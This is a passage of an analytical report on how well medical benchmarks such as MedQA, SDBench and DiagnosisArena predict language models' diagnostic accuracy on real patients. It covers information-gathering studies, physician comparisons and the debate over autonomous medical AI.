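This result differs greatly from those in *MEDIQ*, where asking questions often made performance worse. The models there mostly did not ask, while the simpler system here averaged 9.81 questions per case. MedClarify's framework also discards uninformative replies and turns each useful one into a sentence in the case description. A similar fix helped GPT-3.5 in *MEDIQ*, which suggests that much of the earlier failure came from how the models handled the conversation.

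The simulated patient makes the task easier than a consultation. It answers truthfully, gives one fact at a time and never contradicts itself. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that real patients are often vague or unsure, and that they also volunteer facts nobody asked for. Those extra facts could make diagnosis easier as well as harder.

### Deciding, asking or deferring

Someone gathering information also has to know when to stop. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested this in October 2026 with 50 synthetic patients from DDXPlus. They showed each patient's record to three models at four stages, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence, giving 200 situations. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or pass the case to a clinician. They were not told how much of the record was still hidden.

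The models were Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. At least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When shown the full record, Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases, although there was none left to reveal.

Qwen's requests may be more reasonable than they seem. DDXPlus records contain only symptoms and medical history, so a doctor who had read a full record might still want a blood test or an X-ray. The dataset provides a correct diagnosis for each patient but doesn't specify when a model should ask for more information, so the study can't determine which model judged this best.

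When Qwen did ask, it picked a question from a list of the facts still hidden in that patient's record. Yang and Wu compared its choice with a fact drawn at random from the same list:

| Outcome in 105 situations | Fact chosen by Qwen | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 25 | 20 |
| Passed to a clinician | 34 | 45 |

Qwen gave a diagnosis more often when it made its own choices, but almost as many of the extra diagnoses were wrong as right. None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce.

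It was hard for Qwen to do better than a random pick because every item on the list came from that patient's record. Even a random pick was likely to be relevant, and in 24 of the 105 situations it was the same fact Qwen had chosen. The experiment also allowed only one extra fact. It therefore can't rule out that Qwen would do better than chance if it had to think up its own questions, as a doctor does.

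Qwen made fewer correct diagnoses when it could ask questions or defer. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With those options added, it avoided 14 of the wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of the correct ones. It gained some correct diagnoses in other cases, but still ended with 27 fewer in total and about as many wrong ones as before.

The models in this study chose from a closed list of diseases, as in a multiple-choice exam but with more options. GPT-5.6 Terra also ran with its reasoning switched off, so the results are weak evidence of how well it performs with reasoning on.

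### A simulated diagnostic work-up

The most ambitious test of information gathering comes from Microsoft. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, describe a benchmark in which a model works up a patient from a short opening summary and names the diagnosis in its own words. It works like this:

1. The agent, which is the system under test, reads a summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis.
2. At each turn, it asks questions, orders tests or commits itself to a diagnosis.
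3. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full text of the case. It releases only what the agent asks for. If the agent orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result.
4. Once the agent commits itself, a judge compares its diagnosis with the real one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.
5. The benchmark adds up the cost of the work-up.

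The gatekeeper invents results for tests missing from the case because the agent would learn from a reply of "not available" that the real doctors hadn't thought the test necessary. According to The Decoder, the first version of the benchmark, in 2025, counted each round of questions as a $300 consultation and gave each test the price that a large US health system charged for it in 2023.

Microsoft's own entry, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. According to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, one doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks up to three tests per round, a third argues against whatever the others favour, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the work.

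One case was a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach bypass and a diet almost without fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

An exam question based on this patient would be far easier. The vignette would probably mention the operation, the diet and the gums within a few lines, and seeing "scurvy" among the options would remind the test-taker of a disease few doctors ever see.

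### Results against physicians

Microsoft first reported results in June 2025, when *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) gave a score of up to 85% on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the physicians' rate. According to The Decoder, a version running on OpenAI's o3 correctly diagnosed 79.9% of cases at an average cost of $2,397, while 21 experienced physicians correctly diagnosed 19.9% at $2,963.

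The full study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, with newer models, a second set of cases and a fairer test for the physicians. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

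On a second set, of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A version tuned to save money scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

Microsoft tried language models from several companies in its system, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), reports that the study attributes much of the improvement to stronger models and a further gain to the panel of doctors.

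### Invented results and the physicians' conditions

The physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone. In a hospital, patients like those in the complex cases would usually see specialists, often a team of them, so 36% is a poor estimate of how well medicine handles such patients. Physicians also gained 14 points by using textbooks and the internet, which shows how much their score depends on working conditions.

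The emergency cases partly address this objection, because generalists often see such patients and the gap is still large, at 33 points compared with 47 on the complex cases. The emergency cases also come from hospital records that researchers need permission to use, whereas the journal's cases are published articles that may have been in a language model's training data. The 80% score on the emergency cases therefore makes it less likely that memory explains the 83%.

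The gatekeeper is a harder problem. It invents results for tests absent from the original case, and because it has access to the full case, it may give the textbook result for the patient's disease. Real tests are sometimes misleading. In the earlier example, the test missed 10% of people with disease A and was wrongly positive in 20% of those with B. If a gatekeeper always gave the typical result, positive for A and negative for B, the same test would settle the diagnosis every time, and its value would rise from 0.39 to 0.97 bits. The physicians faced the same gatekeeper, but a system that ordered more of these absent tests than they did would have benefited more.

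Even the genuine results came without anyone having to persuade a frightened patient to have a biopsy, notice a faint rash or decide whether an answer was honest. The running total is in dollars and leaves out pain, risk and the days spent waiting for laboratory results. A system is also not penalized for ignoring a dangerous alternative that the patient turns out not to have, just as it wouldn't be on an exam scored with an answer key.

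Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients would interact with it directly and researchers would compare its assessments with those of physicians. According to Reuters, the study will focus on triage in emergency department waiting rooms. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has not given a start date.

### Why early and later results differ

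The four tests let models gather information in different ways, and two of them still supply the candidate diagnoses or answers:

| Test | How the model gets more facts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIQ (2024) | Its own questions to a simulated patient | Chosen from the exam's options |
| MedClarify (2026) | Its own questions to a simulated patient, scored for usefulness | Free text |
| Yang and Wu (2026) | One item from a list of hidden facts | Chosen from a closed list of diseases |
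| SDBench (2026 version) | Its own questions and test orders | Free text |

The highest score comes from SDBench, even though it uses some of the most difficult cases and has no answer options, which normally makes a test harder. One reason is that the models were stronger. Another is that an SDBench agent can order any test. When Wong and colleagues hid one kind of information at a time from Llama 3.3 70B, hiding laboratory results lowered its score by 19.8 points and hiding images by 16.6, while hiding symptoms or the physical examination lowered it by about 7 each. A system that orders the right scan can therefore learn more than one that mostly questions the patient.

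The instructions given to the model also matter. GPT-5 missed the scurvy on its own, but MAI-DxO found it. 字母榜 reports that GPT-5 and o3 were also slow to revise their first diagnosis in some other cases, a fault that MAI-DxO's arguing doctor is meant to correct.

The poor results of 2024 are therefore no longer a good reason to think that language models can't gather information. But the good results of 2026 came from particular systems in simulations, and the mixed behaviour of the three models in Yang and Wu's study shows that newer models don't automatically have the skill. A MedQA score can't show whether a model has it. GPT-5 answers 96% of MedQA's questions correctly, but a hospital couldn't tell from that score whether it would have asked the patient with the bleeding gums what they ate.

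## How well benchmark scores predict diagnosis elsewhere

A model that scores 96% on MedQA could still depend on the answer options, miss relevant details in a cluttered record or fail to ask the right question. Experiments on each of these weaknesses can't measure how far off a prediction based on the score would be overall. To measure that, researchers have to test models with known scores on other cases, preferably those of real patients.

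### Construct validity

Construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, is an idea that psychologists developed in the 1950s for things nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or depression. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that a language model's medical abilities are similar, and that benchmarks need the same checks as psychological tests. Their running example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire. The evidence for validity comes in three main kinds:

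- Content: whether the test samples the whole task. A 1982 check found that the Beck questionnaire fully covered six of the nine official criteria for depression and left out agitation altogether. A test of differential diagnosis would have to cover drawing up the list and choosing tests as well as naming the final diagnosis.
- Structure: whether the questions measure one ability. A statistical analysis of the Beck questionnaire found two separate dimensions, one for mood and thinking and one for bodily symptoms. MedQA's single score likewise averages questions on diagnosis, treatment and the mechanisms of disease.
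- Criterion: whether scores predict performance that matters. For a claim about diagnosis, the obvious criterion is accuracy on real patients.

Researchers have tested whether USMLE scores predict doctors' later professional success, but a link found in people may not hold for models. Medical students learn to examine and talk to patients while they learn the facts, so a good exam score usually comes with some of those skills, whereas a model can learn the facts without them.

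Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. They found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA, and 40% used hospital data.

### MedQA questions matched to hospital patients

To show that a criterion check is feasible, Alaa and colleagues matched MedQA questions to patients at a large academic medical centre. They took each question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, then searched the hospital's records for ten notes in which a doctor had written the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". They tested models on both and calculated:

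α = P(correct on a matched patient | correct on the MedQA question)

The last column below is calculated from the other three, assuming they all cover the same patients. It is not in the paper, and rounding makes it approximate.

| Model | MedQA | Matched patients | Matched patients, MedQA question right (α) | Matched patients, MedQA question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
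| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer is a weak predictor because α is only slightly higher than a model's overall accuracy on patients. But the overall figure already includes the patients matched to correct answers. The last column gives a fairer comparison, which is more favorable to MedQA. Four of the seven models were more than twice as accurate on patients whose matching question they had answered correctly as on the others. Some of this difference may exist only because easy diseases are easy both on the exam and in patients.

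MedQA did much worse at ranking the models. Llama 3 had the second-lowest MedQA score but the highest accuracy on patients. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between MedQA score and accuracy on patients is about zero. GPT-4 often gave no response to the hospital notes, which makes its result hard to interpret, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to about 0.1.

Seven models, all now old, are too few to establish how well benchmark scores predict diagnosis elsewhere. The matching of patients to vignettes was also crude, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. A patient with the same diagnosis as a vignette may have little else in common with it, and may have come to hospital for another reason.

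The hospital notes also contained far more medical concepts than the vignettes did, and a larger share of those concepts dealt with treatment.

### What a correlation of 0.59 means

*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) compared the benchmark scores of 85 language models with their results in 702 clinical evaluations from 168 published studies. MedQA predicted those results best of the 15 benchmarks, with a Spearman correlation of 0.59.

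A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kim and Yoon also give Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Their tau was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, the model with the higher MedQA score was also the clinically better one in about 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

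Kim and Yoon call their criterion "real-world" clinical performance, which is generous. Clinical vignettes supplied 39% of the evaluations, quizzes 23% and board exams (tests for specialists) 16%. Two-thirds of all the evaluations were multiple-choice. To a large extent, then, the correlation of 0.59 shows that one exam predicts another. It was higher where the other task looked more like MedQA:

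| Source of the clinical evaluation | Tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Board exams | 19 | 0.76 |
| Quizzes | 20 | 0.66 |
| Patients' frequently asked questions | 8 | 0.58 |
| Clinical vignettes | 34 | 0.54 |
| Other | 13 | 0.36 |

Kim and Yoon also divided the tasks by the ability they tested. The correlation was 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.52 for answering patients' questions, 0.48 for overall management and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text. The 0.70 is the study's strongest support for using MedQA as a test of diagnosis, although many of those diagnostic tasks probably had answer options too.

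A valid medical test should also predict clinical performance better than unrelated tests do, but MedQA has only a small advantage. Its correlation with clinical performance was 0.59, compared with 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test. MedQA scores also correlated slightly more with general benchmarks (0.87 on average) than with other medical ones (0.81). The simplest explanation is that newer and larger models are better at almost everything. If so, much of MedQA's correlation with clinical performance reflects general ability.

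The data have other weaknesses. Each task had results for only 3.6 models on average, and with three models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Kim and Yoon had to average many of these rough correlations and estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores from the ones they could find.

### Models with nearly equal scores

The models in Kim and Yoon's studies ranged from small ones that did little better than guessing to GPT-4o. Predicting that GPT-4o will beat a small model from 2023 is easy, but the correlation of 0.59 is of very little use to a hospital choosing between two models that score 95% and 97%.

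The standard adjustment for a narrower range of scores shows why:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here *r* is the correlation in the full group, and *u* is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group. Suppose the standard deviation of MedQA scores is 15 points across all the models but 1 point among the leading ones. Then *u* = 1/15, and a correlation of 0.59 falls to about 0.05. Within the leading group, MedQA scores would predict diagnostic performance little better than chance. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and applies only roughly to rankings, but this conclusion doesn't depend on those details.

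On a test of 1,273 questions, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 1 point either way, which is as large as most of the differences among the leading models of 2026. Kim and Yoon's literature search ended in January 2025, and they note that it missed the arrival of reasoning models.

### The right order at the wrong level

Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't show how often a model will be right. If every model were half as accurate in the clinic as on MedQA, the two rankings would be identical, but a model that scored 96% on MedQA would correctly diagnose 48% of patients.

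Scores on DiagnosisArena, the set of difficult published cases, come close to this. *The Patient Is Always Right?* collects these figures from earlier studies, in which the models answered the DiagnosisArena cases without options:

| Model | MedQA | DiagnosisArena, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 93.3% | 51.1% |
| Llama 70B (version 3.1 for MedQA, 3.3 for DiagnosisArena) | 78.4% | 18.9% |

MedQA scores correctly predict which of the two models does better on DiagnosisArena, but they greatly overstate how accurate both are on its cases. They also understate the gap between the models, which is 15 points on MedQA and 32 on DiagnosisArena. The o3 model was wrong about 7% of the time on MedQA and 49% of the time on DiagnosisArena.

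o3's accuracy drops from 93.3% to 51.1% on DiagnosisArena for at least two reasons, which are that the cases are harder and the model has no options to choose from. The newer GPT-6 Sol got 82.4% of DiagnosisArena cases right when choosing from four diagnoses, but no result without options is available for that model, so the two effects can't be separated. DiagnosisArena also leaves out cases that models found easy, so 51.1% probably underestimates o3's accuracy on ordinary patients, while 93.3% probably overestimates it.

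### Dermatology consultations at Yale

A direct comparison with hospital records is possible for two models in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, which used both the JAMA Clinical Challenge and the 2,019 Yale dermatology records. The Yale consultations took place in emergency departments and hospital wards between 2014 and 2023, and the models diagnosed them without any options. The last column is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis matched one in the record:

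| Model | JAMA cases, four options | JAMA score corrected for guessing | Yale records, first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5% | 54.0% | 58.7% |

The JAMA scores are 7 to 11 points too high without the correction and about 4 points too low with it. Diagnosing real patients without answer options was therefore not much harder for these models than diagnosing journal cases with them, so multiple choice predicted diagnosis much better here than in DiagnosisArena. A likely reason for the small difference is that the journals choose unusual cases, while hospital dermatologists also see common rashes.

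The agreement between the JAMA and Yale scores may be partly luck. The JAMA scores average eight specialties, while the Yale records cover only one. The Yale records were also easier to diagnose from than a patient would be, because a dermatology team had already taken the history and described the skin in technical terms. On the other hand, the Yale scores may be too low, because a language model decided which diagnoses matched, and a similar procedure in an earlier study of the same consultations missed about a fifth of the matches that dermatologists accepted.

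To test whether improvements carry over between the JAMA cases and the Yale records, the researchers also gave the models passages from medical literature that a search program picked for each case. With the ordinary version of this method, the 8B model's JAMA score fell by 0.3 points, but its accuracy on the Yale records rose by 8.2 points. A developer who relied on the JAMA cases would have dropped a change that helped considerably with real records. For the 70B model, the same method made little difference to either score.

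An accuracy figure can also hide the most serious mistakes. Dermatologists reviewed the 8B model's answers for 40 of the records and found that it had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six.

Both models date from 2024. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, scored 85.4% on the JAMA cases, but the researchers could not run it on the Yale records because the data had to stay on the institution's computers. This is a common obstacle, and Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals could get round it by testing public benchmarks against their own records and publishing only the resulting validity scores.

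### Emergency patients and physicians

Doctors do worse on real patients than on textbook cases, so a model's lower accuracy in the clinic than on exams doesn't show that it is worse than a doctor. Studies that test both on the same cases avoid this problem, but the results of early ones varied widely. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 of them, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best model in each study got between 25% and 97.8% of first diagnoses right. By the review's count, clinicians were more accurate in 20 of the 30. The reviewers rated 20 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because the diagnoses were already known. None of the 30 studies used a model to diagnose patients during their care.

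A stronger study, by researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School, appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026. It tested o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. According to the American magazine Reason, the tests included real emergency department cases, and two senior physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. At triage, when little information was available, the results were:

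| | Exact or very close diagnosis |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 67.1% |
| First physician | 55.3% |
| Second physician | 50.0% |

Kim and Yoon cite a MedQA score of 96% for the same model, so its error rate was about 4% on the exam and 33% at triage. Someone who expected the same accuracy at triage as on the exam would have trusted the model far too much. Both doctors still did worse than the model, so looking only at its 33% error rate might have led someone to wrongly prefer the doctors.

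The model's lead over physicians also depended on the cases. On published case studies, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time, against about 30% for physicians, a lead of about 48 points. On the emergency cases, it led one physician by 12 points and the other by 17. The scoring differed, so these gaps aren't strictly comparable, but Microsoft's system also had a smaller lead on emergency cases than on journal cases in SDBench. Difficult published cases probably exaggerate models' lead over doctors on ordinary patients.

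### Doctors and patients who use a model

In practice, a person usually decides how to use a model's output. In October 2024, Ethan Goh, Jonathan Chen and colleagues published a randomised trial in *JAMA Network Open* that tested whether a chatbot helps physicians diagnose. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the chatbot alone was more accurate than the physicians, even those who could consult it, so physicians with access did not get the full benefit of its accuracy.

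IT之家 reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), pointed to a February 2026 *Nature* article in which most patients had difficulty getting the medical advice they needed from AI chatbots. This can happen even when a model is highly accurate on vignettes. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has the important facts, but patients mention those facts only 70% of the time and act on a correct answer only 70% of the time. If the model is never right without the facts, 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 47% of patients end up doing the right thing. A better exam score could raise this hypothetical figure to at most 49%, while better questions and clearer explanations could double it.

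### The dispute over AI without doctors

A public argument over how to read this evidence began in August 2026, when *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors. Khosla's firm has posted the essay's opening online. After reviewing articles on medical AI published since January 2024, the four writers say AI already "rivals or outperforms" physicians at five tasks: obtaining relevant information from patients, establishing a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Their evidence includes results from Microsoft's diagnostic system (Physicians Practice, 2026).

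They also expect AI alone to give better care in these tasks than physicians working with or without it, because models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them may lose skills. The medical reference service epocrates quotes their conclusion that this prospect is "unsettling but seems probable", and says they expect AI to work autonomously in some parts of care by 2030.

Whyte replied that some of the studies the essay cites are simulations, not blinded trials, and that others contradict the essay's conclusions. The AMA wants doctors to lead any care that uses AI. Two days after the essay appeared, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported that the AMA had just released a framework that keeps doctors central to patient care.

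The objection about simulations applies to much of the evidence, including SDBench. It is weaker against the *Science* study, which used real cases and blinded judges, but o1-preview did not have to question or examine anyone in that study, and nobody's treatment depended on its answer. The evidence therefore supports the essay best on diagnosis from information that someone else has collected. It is weaker on obtaining that information from patients, where Whyte's example from *Nature* counts against the essay, although stronger models have come out since.

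A doctor who reviews an AI system's answers can make the results worse. Suppose the system diagnoses 85 of 100 patients correctly, and the doctor corrects 40% of its 15 mistakes but wrongly overrules 10% of its 85 right answers. That adds 6 correct diagnoses and removes 8.5, so the total falls to 82.5. To improve the results, the doctor has to be more than 5.7 times (85/15) as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. If the system is right 95% of the time, the ratio rises to 19.

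Goh and Chen's trial is consistent with this argument. But a doctor who has examined the patient may have information the system lacks, which makes it easier to tell which answers are wrong. An experiment in which both read the same text removes this advantage, so it can't show whether a doctor at the bedside would meet the required ratio. A trial with real patients could show this if it compared doctors alone, AI alone and both together. Microsoft's planned study at Beth Israel would make part of this comparison by testing its system against physicians.

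Accurate diagnosis may not be enough to improve care, either. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution, citing medicine's decades of work on improving quality. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Robert Wachter (2026) accepts more of the essay's argument, though the essay criticises his book. He agrees that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, which many doctors had thought only people could do. He disagrees about the rest of a doctor's work, beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment, and how much patients will continue to value it.
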